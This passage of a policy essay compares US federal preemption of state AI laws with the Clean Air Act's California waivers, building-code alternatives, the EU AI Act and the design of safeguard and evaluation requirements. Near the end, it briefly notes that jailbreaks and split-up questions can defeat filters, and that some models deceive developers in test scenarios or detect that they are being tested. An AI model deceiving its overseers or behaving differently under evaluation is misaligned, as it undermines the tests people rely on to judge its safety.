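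4. Section 177, which Congress added in 1977, lets other states with air-quality problems adopt California's standards. Their version must be identical, and they must give carmakers two years' notice. They may not change the rules in a way that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle".

The federal standard is therefore a floor for carmakers, but states may not require more than it does, except that California may set a stricter standard and other states may adopt California's. A carmaker never faces more than two sets of rules. It can build one car for California and the states that adopt its standard and another for the rest of the country, or build the California car for the whole country.

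In 1977 Congress provided for California's standards to be judged taken together, so that the state could accept a weaker limit on carbon monoxide in return for a stricter one on nitrogen oxides, which were worse for its smog. The EPA compares the whole Californian package with the federal one and does not have to check that each Californian limit is at least as strict as its federal counterpart.

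### What California's stricter rules led to

California has used its power often, and the EPA has granted more than a hundred waivers. Several of the state's rules later spread to the whole country. Starting with the 1988 model year, California required cars to carry computers that detect faults in their emission controls, and a more advanced version became a federal requirement in 1996. In 2002 the state passed a law to limit greenhouse gases from cars, when no federal rule did. The EPA refused a waiver in 2008 and granted it in 2009, when the Obama administration, California and the carmakers agreed on a national standard that began with the 2012 model year. By the mid-2020s more than a dozen other states were following at least some of California's rules, and they and California made up about two-fifths of the new-car market.

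This sequence fits Buzbee's argument well. One state tried something, other states copied it, and the federal government adopted it after the costs were better known. His 2009 essay describes a political version of the same pattern, in which state laws lead industries that had opposed regulation to ask for a federal law. But the history cannot show how much of this would have happened without the states acting first. Federal officials were also tightening their own limits during these decades, and exhaust-cleaning technology was improving for several reasons.

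California also overreached at least once. In 1990 it ordered the largest carmakers to make 2% of their sales in the state zero-emission vehicles by 1998, and 10% by 2003. Batteries were not good enough, and the state dropped the 1998 target in 1996 and then weakened the later ones several times. Drivers in most of the country never faced the rule. This is roughly the third case in the invented example. The mistake stayed fairly small because California could see the results and reverse itself.

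### How Congress took the waivers back

The arrangement depends on the EPA granting waivers, and since 2008 that has depended on who is president. The EPA refused a waiver that year, approved one in 2009, withdrew part of one in 2019 under the first Trump administration, and restored it in 2022 under President Biden. In December 2024 it approved California's most ambitious rule, which required 35% of new cars in the 2026 model year to be zero-emission vehicles or plug-in hybrids, rising to 100% in 2035. About a dozen states had adopted the rule or were planning to.

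Congress cancelled that waiver in 2025, along with two others for trucks. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate overturn a recent federal rule by a simple majority vote that cannot be filibustered. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had both concluded that waivers were not rules of the kind the Act covers, but the Senate passed the resolutions in May, and President Trump signed them on 12 June. The Act also bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form, so a later administration may be unable to grant the same waivers again.

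Supporters of the resolutions made the democratic objection that California was in effect deciding for the nation whether people could go on buying petrol cars, because no carmaker can ignore two-fifths of the market. California and ten other states sued on the day of the signing, arguing that Congress had misused the Congressional Review Act and taken away a power they had under the Clean Air Act. Several truck makers had also agreed with California in 2023 to meet its standards however the courts ruled on them. In October 2025, in a related dispute, a federal judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing that agreement.

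Federal rules were getting weaker at the same time. In July 2025 Congress cut the fines for missing fuel-economy standards to zero. In February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the federal greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. Health and environmental groups also challenged that decision in court.

People who want cars to emit less carbon dioxide can see this as the situation Buzbee warned about, because the federal limits were removed while the law still kept states from setting their own. Others thought the old limits were too strict and can see the change as elected officials correcting an error. Both groups can agree that, in AI legislation, an exception that a federal official must approve for one state at a time can disappear soon after an election. Such an exception gives companies that plan years ahead less certainty than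 the text of the statute suggests.

### The federal proposals for AI

In the summer of 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have replaced nearly all AI-specific state laws with "essentially nothing", in the words of the Institute for Law & AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Because an executive order cannot displace state law, the one President Trump signed in December 2025 relied on lawsuits by the Justice Department, conditions on federal grants and a request for legislation. EducationCounsel (2025) reports that officials were to draft a "uniform Federal policy framework for AI" that would preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety.

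In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", in favour of a minimally burdensome national standard, though Biometric Update describes the recommendations as more nuanced than blanket preemption. Much would depend on who decides which burdens are undue and on what evidence, a gap that Buzbee's committee was meant to fill.

White House pressure can stop a state bill without a federal statute. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, introduced a bill on frontier AI. It died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter calling it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator and will join the Senate.

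Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have preempted state laws on the development of models for three years but left laws on their use alone. A state could have regulated how a hospital uses a model, for instance, but not how the developer tests it. The draft would also have given the federal government power over the minimum quality of developers' disclosures, so officials could have raised a weak federal requirement without going back to Congress. If they had not raised it, states could not have imposed a stricter one until the three years ended.

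The Washington Examiner opinion article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected that the draft would set a federal ceiling where the states had set a floor. It also said that Illinois's SB 315 would survive, which is hard to reconcile with Roll Call's account of the draft's effect on state frontier laws. If readers of the draft cannot agree on whether SB 315, the country's strictest frontier AI law, would survive, companies would have little certainty until a court ruled. The Institute for Law & AI thought the draft should not pass as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

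**The FRONTIER Act would set a narrower, permanent ceiling.** Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the Act, a revised version of the draft's frontier provisions, on 23 July 2026. It would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also create a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes one sponsor, Scott Franklin, as saying that coverage depends on how much a company invests in AI research and development, which is close to the spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

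The sponsors want "a single, clear national standard" to replace what one of them, Scott Peters, calls a "fifty-state patchwork". Many safety organisations also welcomed the bill, according to *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, though with some flaws. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argued that independent verifiers would let oversight adapt in a way that static rules cannot. This partly addresses Buzbee's fear that a ceiling freezes the law, because some adaptation could happen within the federal system. However, auditors can only improve how they check the duties in the statute, not add new ones.

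Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, set out the main objections in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to set up. The wording might also reach state laws that protect patients and consumers. The bill displaces fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but the preemption has no end date. ARI also objects that developers themselves would weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model, though the government could halt a deployment afterwards.

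The timing problem is probably the easiest to fix. If the Act took effect in 2027 and displaced Illinois's law, but there were no working federal auditors until 2029, developers would face no compulsory audit for two years, even though both governments had voted for one. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Such a clause would add little to companies' costs, because they would have to comply with the state laws in the meantime anyway.

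**A ceiling in exchange for stronger federal powers.** *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September 2026 Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat involved. Under the proposal, the bill would override state AI laws, and developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

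Giving up state authority is less of a loss if the federal government gains the power to block a model's release, which no state law now in force gives officials. But federal officials might not use that power, and a state attorney general who thought them too lenient would have no state law to enforce. Buzbee wants to preserve state enforcement as a backup.

On 19 November 2026, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, who represents Utah, says it leaves room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,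 2026). Support for state authority is less partisan than the executive order might suggest.

| Proposal | Effect on state law | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; lawsuits, grant conditions and a request for legislation | Led to White House recommendations in March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Three-year ceiling on laws about developing models | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act replaced its frontier provisions |
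| FRONTIER Act | Permanent ceiling on transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk | Referred to two House committees on 23 July 2026; no further action by September |
| Senate draft | Would override state AI laws | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no text published |
| SAFE AI Act | Floor; states may add to it | Outline published in November 2026; bill text still to come |

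LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the committees on energy and commerce and on science. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Thune and Cruz will lose the positions from which they led the Senate talks. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, wants mandatory independent evaluations of the leading companies and liability for the harm their products cause. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are still debating how best to move quickly. President Trump can veto whatever they pass, so a federal floor that leaves the states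 entirely free looks unlikely before 2029 unless he changes his position or Congress overrides him.

### Would two standards work for models?

None of these proposals copies the Clean Air Act. A law that did would set a federal standard for AI, allow one state to set a stricter one, and let other states adopt that state's standard unchanged. Having at most two standards would answer the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. It would also still allow a state to correct a weak federal rule.

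How well the vehicle emissions approach would work for AI models depends on the duty. A carmaker can build two versions of a car, but a developer is unlikely to train one model for California and another for Texas. It can switch off some features by location and might add stricter filters in some states, but training and most testing happen once, before anyone uses the model. A stricter state rule on safeguards or evaluations would therefore tend to become the national rule. This makes the objection that one state governs everyone stronger for models than it was for cars, though it is weaker for transparency and incident reporting, where a company can easily send different documents to different governments.

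Floors also combine more easily than fixed standards. A company that faces two reporting deadlines can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one, but if two governments each prescribe their own test protocol in detail, the company has to run both tests. The limit of two sets of rules therefore matters most when the rules are fixed standards. If the federal and state rules are all floors that measure the same thing, a company only has to meet the highest, so limiting their number reduces its compliance work less.

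The current patchwork of state laws is small, because New York and Illinois largely copied California and, as CSIS finds, the most demanding state bills have failed. The case for a ceiling rests largely on laws that other states might pass later. States could well pass such laws, but Congress could wait until they do, or let companies bring evidence of particular conflicts.

OpenAI has promoted what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that together form a national standard while Congress debates. This resembles section 177 without a statute behind it, and it needs no waiver that a president could withdraw. But it lacks section 177's rule against a third version, so any state can depart from the template, as Illinois did by requiring audits. AI companies would also have a say in which template each legislature copies, and they have an obvious interest in a mild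 one.

Congress would also have to choose the state. California is the natural candidate because it legislated first and has the most developers. But if it had been the only state allowed to go further in 2026, Illinois could not have required audits, because California had dropped outside evaluation from SB 53. For cars, restricting other states in this way was justified because California had a large air-quality agency with decades of experience and the strongest reason to act. No state yet has a comparable agency for frontier AI. A law could let any state propose the second standard and then hold all the others to the first one approved, but that would reward states for acting quickly rather than for writing a good standard.

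The test for a waiver would also be harder to apply. The EPA can compare two packages of limits because both are measured in grams of pollutant per mile. A federal duty of care and a state duty to hire auditors have no common unit, so an official comparing them could reach either answer without being obviously wrong. Given what the administration wrote to Utah, its officials would probably decide against the state. The permission for states to require more would be safer if the statute itself granted it for named subjects, such as audits and incident reports. A body like Buzbee's committee could hear evidence if a company claimed that the state and federal standards really conflicted. A later Congress could still repeal the permission, as the events of 2025 showed.

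A version of Section 177 for frontier AI would also have to drop the two-year notice period. A carmaker needs that long to redesign an engine, but in two years a frontier developer will have replaced its best model several times. A few months' notice would be enough for reports and audits. A new safeguard might need longer if the developer had to train its next model differently instead of adding the safeguard to an existing one.

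## Writing safeguard requirements: evidence from building codes

A safeguard requirement is harder for any government to word than a deadline. A filter that stops people from getting help with a biological weapon may fail next month, when someone publishes a new jailbreak, and the best protection in two years may be something no legislator has heard of today. Writers of building codes have faced a slower version of this problem for about a century, because builders keep inventing materials and methods after a code is written.

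### Two ways to comply with a building code

Most American states and cities base their rules for larger buildings on the International Building Code, a model code from the International Code Council, an association of building officials and others in the industry. A builder can follow the construction the code prescribes, such as a listed type of wall with a listed fire rating, or propose an alternative. According to the International Code Council's *2024 International Building Code Errata* (2024), the code is "not intended to prevent the installation of any material". A builder may use any alternative that the code does not specifically prohibit, provided the local building official has approved it.

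The International Code Council's *2024 IFC/IBC Code Change Proposal* (2023) and WABO's *2024 IBC Update*, from Washington State's building officials, set out how approval works:

1. The builder applies in writing to the building official, who usually works for the city or county.
2. The builder shows that the alternative fits the intent of the code and is at least equivalent to the prescribed construction in quality, strength, effectiveness, durability, fire safety and other kinds of safety, as far as each applies.
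3. Any tests must be large enough in scale to predict how the product will perform once installed, and the official must accept whoever carries them out.
4. The official may also ask for a peer review, by a reviewer whom the official approves.
5. An official who refuses must give reasons in writing.

The prescribed construction therefore also serves as a benchmark. The builder only has to show that the new wall is as good as the listed one, so nobody has to decide in the abstract how much fire a wall should withstand. In effect, the code's prescriptive standards set the minimum level of safety that any alternative must meet.

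Much depends on the building official. *Construction referees* (Ellis, 2018) compares the official to a referee who has to write the rules during the game and is expected to write the same ones as every other referee. Ellis recommends using an evaluation service, a company that certifies new products for officials everywhere. The best-known one drafts its criteria in public and puts them to a vote of building officials. Independent laboratories then run or witness the tests, engineers review the results, and an inspector visits the factory at least once a year. Ellis works for a manufacturer and sits on that service's board, so he has an interest in recommending it. Still, a small town's building official can hardly be an expert on every new resin, and a published report at least gives her a starting point.

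### Thousands of judges or one

Local judgement can slow the spread of good ideas for reasons that have little to do with safety. In *Regulatory Barriers to the Diffusion of Innovation*, Oster and Quigley (1977) looked at whether a cross-section of American jurisdictions permitted four building innovations in 1970, and when they had begun to do so. They tested whether the characteristics of local firms, unions, building officials and housing demand explained the differences. The education of the chief building official, the extent of unionisation and the relative size of local housebuilders all affected how the innovations spread. Richer communities also tended to avoid newer codes with cost-saving features.

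The innovations were the same everywhere, so these results suggest that permission depended on what the official knew and who stood to lose from a change, as well as on the engineering. But these are correlations, and towns with better-educated officials probably differed in other ways too. *Building Codes and Housing* warns that even when a code permits a cheaper method, builders may ignore it out of habit, for lack of skills or information, or because they expect buyers to dislike it. It also suggests that codes add much less to the cost of new housing than zoning does.

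Congress took the judgement away from local officials for manufactured homes, which are built in factories and delivered by road. Since 1976, these homes have had to meet a national code from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). A state or city may not enforce its own construction or safety standard on anything the federal code covers unless the two are identical. HUD-approved agencies check the designs and the factories, so a manufacturer can sell the same home in many states.

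States can't require more than this code does, but manufacturers can build better homes than it requires. A manufacturer can also ask HUD for permission to depart from the code if the result will perform as well. So the national code allows equivalent alternatives too, but one federal department decides on them instead of thousands of local officials.

The disadvantage is that everyone has to wait when that department is slow. HUD tightened its wind requirements in 1994, two years after Hurricane Andrew wrecked thousands of manufactured homes in Florida, but its energy requirements then stayed much the same for decades. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Energy to write new ones, which it finished in 2022 and then postponed. In the meantime, a city could require better insulation in ordinary new houses but not in manufactured homes.

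Having one body approve new safeguards makes more sense for frontier AI than for houses, since there are only a few developers and few officials anywhere who could assess their safeguards. If each state decided for itself, New York might approve a new safeguard that California rejected, and a developer that serves the same model in both states would have to satisfy the more sceptical state. But if the statute leaves the decision to one body, it should also set a deadline for that decision.

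### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand went further than most countries in freeing builders from prescriptive rules. Its Building Act of 1991 led to a performance-based code, which came into force at the start of 1993. The old prescriptive standards survived as "acceptable solutions", optional published methods that were automatically deemed to satisfy the code. Builders who preferred an "alternative solution" had to persuade the local authority, on reasonable grounds, that it met the code's sometimes very general requirements. One of the main aims of this approach was to encourage innovation, and Mumford (2011), in *Best Practice Regulation*, calls it an unusually pure application of the performance-based philosophy.

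The innovation that followed was a Mediterranean style of house with balconies, no eaves, and a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains that New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its wind drives rain into cracks and joints. These houses often had no cavity behind the skin to drain the water. From 1995 the timber frame was often untreated as well, so it rotted.

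The accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had the problem. Their consensus figure of 42,000 was about one in eight of the homes built in those years. They put repairs and related costs at NZ$11.3 billion, and some building experts have suggested about twice as much.

May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, treats the crisis mainly as a failure of accountability. The Act let builders choose their methods, but nobody effectively had to guarantee the results:

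- The Act did not require inspections during construction, so nobody had to look at a wall before the cladding hid it.
- Owners and developers could choose between the local authority and a private certifier, and the authority had to accept the private certifier's approval.
- Many certifiers had poor training, and neither they nor the local authorities could judge how the new cladding systems would perform.
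- The Building Industry Authority, the national body in charge, gave them little guidance on alternative methods.

A building developer could therefore build where officials were lenient and then pick the less strict of two checkers. May calls the result a race to the bottom, and adds in *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007) that shortfalls like these can lead to subtle forms of regulatory capture. The same could happen with AI, because an official who cannot evaluate a new safeguard will tend to rely on the people who can, and most of them work for the AI developer.

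Mumford adds that under the old system, committees of experts had changed the standards gradually. After 1991, local officials, certifiers and builders had to make the same sort of judgement without the necessary expertise. Apparently nobody formally assessed the risks of the new cladding, and officials had no system for learning how the houses were performing.

The form of the rule did contribute. A government inquiry found that the code had too little detail about keeping out moisture and that no approved methods existed for making these buildings weathertight. Without such a method, officials had nothing to compare the new cladding with. But the prescriptive route was not safe either, because a revised timber standard allowed untreated framing and the Authority later accepted that standard as a deemed-to-satisfy solution.

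It is unclear whether the old rules would have prevented the crisis. British Columbia and parts of the United States had similar trouble with damp under quite different rules. In a 2003 article that Layton quotes, May concluded that houses would have leaked under the old rules too, but that somebody would probably have noticed and dealt with the problem before it grew so large. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) also questions the common view that the performance-based law was to blame. It seems most likely that the loose rule allowed the mistake, and that weak inspection and the lack of feedback let builders repeat it for about ten years.

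Layton also doubts that the $11.3 billion measures the cost of the reform. He makes a series of rough adjustments:

| Adjustment | Remaining cost (NZ$ billion) |
|---|---|
| The original estimate, in 2008 prices | 11.3 |
| Convert to 1991 prices | 5.6 |
| Discount future repairs to 1991 at 8% a year | 1.9 |
| Leave out three years of failures that would probably have happened anyway | 1.46 |
| Take out sales tax | 1.30 |
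| Add 10% for buildings other than homes | 1.43 |

New Zealand built about $77 billion worth of buildings between 1993 and 2005, in 1991 prices. Layton calculates that the reform would have paid for itself if it raised the industry's productivity by about 1.8%. However, he discounts the cost of repairs but not the value of construction. If construction was spread evenly over those years, discounting it the same way reduces it to about $44 billion and raises the necessary productivity gain to about 3.3%. A gain of that size is possible, but Layton does not measure it, and his figure also leaves out residents' illness and stress.

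According to Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, New Zealand replaced this regime in 2004 with one that was still performance-based but more conservative. Anyone approving building work now had to be accredited, and when Layton wrote, 69 councils were accredited and no private firms were.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a west London tower block, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. Contractors had recently covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. Requirement B4(1) of the Building Regulations, a short performance standard, requires external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the tower's walls did not.

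The law therefore already prohibited the wall, but the guidance, tests and checks that the industry used to judge compliance failed.

Most designers consulted Approved Document B, the government's guidance on fire safety. It accepted a Class 0 rating, which came from small-scale tests, for the surface of a tall building's walls. A product with a metal face could do well in these tests even if its core was dangerous. In 2001, panels of this type burned fiercely in a large-scale test for the government, but officials neither published the result nor tightened the guidance.

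Product testing failed too. Arconic manufactured flat panels that other firms cut and folded, then either riveted to the wall or hung on it as shallow boxes called cassettes. In Arconic's own fire tests, the cassettes did far worse than the riveted panels, and the company concealed this from the body that certified the product. The inquiry also saw no evidence that anyone had tested the flat panel, as it left the factory, to British or European standards.

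The local council's building control department then failed to check the design properly, and each firm involved assumed someone else was responsible for fire safety. Similarly, a 2009 review in New Zealand found that many designers thought meeting the code was the builder's job, while builders thought it was the job of the authority that issued the building consent.

The word "adequately" gave designers so little direction that the guidance became the rule in practice. That was a weakness in the form of the law, but the other failures would have undermined a prescriptive standard too. If the law had required Class 0 panels, the cladding on Grenfell Tower would probably have been legal. Critics have argued that the inquiry blamed manufacturers too much and the public bodies responsible for supervising them too little.

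England has since combined the two kinds of rule. In December 2018 it banned combustible materials from the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall and kept B4(1) for everything else. The UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response One Year On* covers a "Fundamental Review" of the guidance.

### Three drafts of one AI duty

None of the American state laws on frontier AI prescribes a safeguard or a level of protection. A legislature that wanted to do so for biological misuse could write the duty in at least three ways:

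- **A prescribed filter:** "The developer must run the regulator's filter on every question and every answer, and must block whatever the filter flags."
- **A required result:** "The developer's safeguards must prevent outside testers from obtaining usable instructions for a listed biological agent in more than one of every thousand attempts."
- **A result with a deemed-to-satisfy solution:** "The developer must achieve the required result. A developer that installs the regulator's current package of safeguards complies. Other safeguards also comply if the regulator finds that they protect at least as well."

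Suppose a developer finds that it can leave the most dangerous virology out of a model's training data, so that the model never learns much of what a filter would block. This protection might still work if someone stole the model's weights, but a filter would not.

Under a rule that prescribes a filter, the developer may do this but must still run the filter, even if it now does little except refuse legitimate questions from biologists. An official can easily check compliance. But every developer would be using the same filter, so one good jailbreak might work on every frontier model in the country. A filter that looks at one exchange at a time would also miss someone who splits a dangerous project into many harmless-looking questions.

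If the rule requires a result, the developer can rely on the training data alone, as long as the model passes. But the developer won't know whether it complies until somebody has settled how to measure the failure rate. A vaguer requirement, such as "adequate safeguards", would be easier to write but would repeat the problem with B4(1).

The third draft seems best. A developer without a better method can install the package and know it is complying, while the developer with the new training method can apply to use that instead. The package might include filters on questions and answers, monitoring across each user's conversations, identity checks for scientists who need fewer restrictions, and a deadline for fixing newly reported jailbreaks.

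This approach also fits Schuett and colleagues' advice to keep duties on misuse abstract for now. They treat who should specify a requirement separately from how specific it should be. Here the legislature would set the result, and a technical agency would write the package and could change it without a new law. One of their examples of a specific rule is that developers must fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. If a legislature had put this rule in a statute, it would have to amend the statute whenever developers found a better way to train.

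Like Class 0, the package could stay in force after officials had reason to know that it didn't work. Three additions would help. The package should expire after, say, twelve months unless the regulator has retested it against current attacks. The regulator should have to withdraw it quickly once there is good evidence that it fails. And a developer who knows that the package doesn't work on its own model should not be able to rely on it.

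The last of these would make the package less of a safe harbour, and companies would probably object. In New Zealand, officials had to treat work that followed an "acceptable solution" as compliant, while in England following an Approved Document only counts as evidence of compliance. The English approach gives a company less certainty, but frontier models vary more than timber frames do, and a package that worked on one model might fail on another.

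A legislature could also borrow from England's ban on combustible cladding and prohibit a few clearly dangerous practices. A flat prohibition works well when officials already know what to prohibit. For example, the legislature might forbid developers to offer anonymous users a highly capable model with its biological safeguards switched off.

### Who would judge equivalence, and on what evidence

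A single national body with its own technical staff should probably judge whether safeguards meet the requirements. Such a body is possible, since Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models and their safeguards. AI developers should not be able to choose another judge, as building developers could in New Zealand, and any outside reviewer should answer to the regulator. Auditors raise the same problem because they depend on the companies that pay them.

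The procedure could follow the International Building Code fairly closely. The developer would apply in writing, and the regulator would have, for example, 60 days to approve the alternative or refuse it with reasons. Until then, the developer could release the model with the standard package in place, so a slow decision would delay only the alternative safeguard. The regulator would publish its decision, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

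The regulator could use the standard package as a benchmark for judging a developer's alternative. Suppose it has equally skilled testers attack the same model with each, and they succeed in 60 of 1,000 attempts against the package and 30 of 1,000 against the alternative. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. But it wouldn't prove that either version meets the one-in-a-thousand target, and here both clearly miss it, so the regulator would have to improve the package as well. If both did meet the target, the alternative would have a good claim to be equivalent.

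The tests would also have to involve the model as customers will use it, with the same tools, settings and fine-tuning, just as a panel should be tested in the form in which a builder hangs it on the wall. Testers need time to learn how a new safeguard works, since an unfamiliar defence may look strong only because nobody has practised breaking it. Safeguards should also meet the building code's criterion of durability, which means they should still work months after they pass. The regulator should be able to retest a safeguard and withdraw its approval if it fails.

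Tests can't cover everything, so the developer should also submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the developer that removed virology from its training data, the argument might run like this:

1. The main claim is that the model does not significantly increase anybody's chance of making a listed agent.
2. The model lacks the necessary knowledge, as tests without any filters show.
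3. Users cannot easily put the knowledge back, because the developer screens fine-tuning data and has tested what happens when someone supplies the missing papers.
4. If somebody does get dangerous help, monitoring will probably catch it before the person can finish.
5. The developer will repeat the tests after any major change and will withdraw the claim if the results get worse.

A reviewer can challenge each step separately. If the model can easily learn the missing virology from papers that a user uploads, the third step fails, and so does the whole argument, even with good scores on the second step.

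Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In a safety case, the operator must explain why the installation is safe, instead of leaving an inspector to look for what is wrong. But preparing one can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. An AI developer that already wants to release its model might easily make the same mistake. The regulator therefore needs staff who can find dangers the developer left out, which is much harder than checking the ones it listed.

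### Europe's harmonised standards

The EU's AI Act uses a version of the third draft for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. The Act sets general requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and risk management, and European standards bodies then write detailed technical standards. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a "harmonised standard", and the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. A company may use another method but must then show that the method meets the requirements. Authorities can still act against a system that complies with the rules but turns out to be dangerous.

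The Commission asked in 2023 for the standards to be ready by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date by a wide margin. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and the postponement became law on 27 July 2026. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

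The missing standards were the main reason the Commission gave for the delay, and the design of its proposal suggests that this reason was sincere. The duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the member states kept only the fixed dates. But there were also other reasons. Several governments had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules, large European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission was trying to lighten digital regulation generally.

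Companies could legally have complied without the standards, and the Commission could have written common specifications instead. But without a standard, thousands of companies would have had to work out for themselves what the general requirements meant. A deemed-to-satisfy solution is optional in law, but firms may come to depend on it so heavily that governments hesitate to enforce a duty that lacks one.

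The Act's duties on general-purpose models, by contrast, began on schedule in August 2025, without a harmonised standard. Developers could follow the Code of Practice, which had appeared a few weeks earlier, some months late. Far fewer companies also had to prepare. For a duty on biological misuse, the legislature could fix the starting date in the statute and let the regulator issue a temporary package if the full one was not ready. If neither was ready by then, each developer would have to submit a safety case, which is reasonable to ask of a handful of very large companies.

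## Writing evaluation requirements: thresholds and test methods

A safety case is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and the same is true of a rule that safeguards may fail no more than once in a thousand attempts. Anyone drafting a testing duty has to choose the property to measure, the test, the pass level and the consequence of failing. These choices depend on one another. A very strict pass level achieves nothing if no affordable test can show whether a model meets it, and failing a crude test is a poor reason to keep a model off the market.

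### Finding something to measure

A floor needs a quantity that officials can measure and compare. Otherwise nobody can say whether a developer has reached the minimum or gone beyond it. Car exhaust has such a quantity in grams per mile, but "help with making a biological weapon" has no unit, and the companies that test for it define it differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 developers as of December 2025. Four of their thresholds covering biological weapons show the range:

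| Developer | Whose ability matters | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Extra expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI |
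| Microsoft | Experts working on a new threat, or people with some scientific education working on a known one | Meaningful help in developing and delivering it |

A model could cross one of these thresholds and not another, even if all four companies tested it perfectly.

The baseline in a threshold matters as much as the adjective. Suppose 2% of novices complete a dangerous procedure with a search engine, 6% with last year's models and 7% with a new one. The new model more than triples the success rate compared with the search engine, but adds only one percentage point compared with last year's models. If a rule compares each model with whatever is already on the market, a long series of small increases may never trigger it. Meta's policy tends toward this kind of comparison, since its test is what a model would "uniquely enable". A drafter can avoid the problem by fixing the baseline at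 a date or by excluding AI from it.

Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the risks are still poorly understood. Magic and xAI rely more on benchmark scores, and the EU Code requires risk tiers to be "measurable". Scores are easy to compare, but they measure a model's answers rather than what people can do after reading them, which is the law's concern.

Some safety properties are harder still to quantify. A model might deceive its developer in 3 of one team's 200 invented scenarios and in none or 40 of another team's, because the result depends heavily on which scenarios the testers invent. Some models also detect that they are being tested, which makes the result less reliable. A legislature can require developers to test for such properties and report their methods, but it has little basis yet for setting a pass level.

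### What a direct measurement costs

The most direct way to test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work is to have them do the work with and without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a test with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

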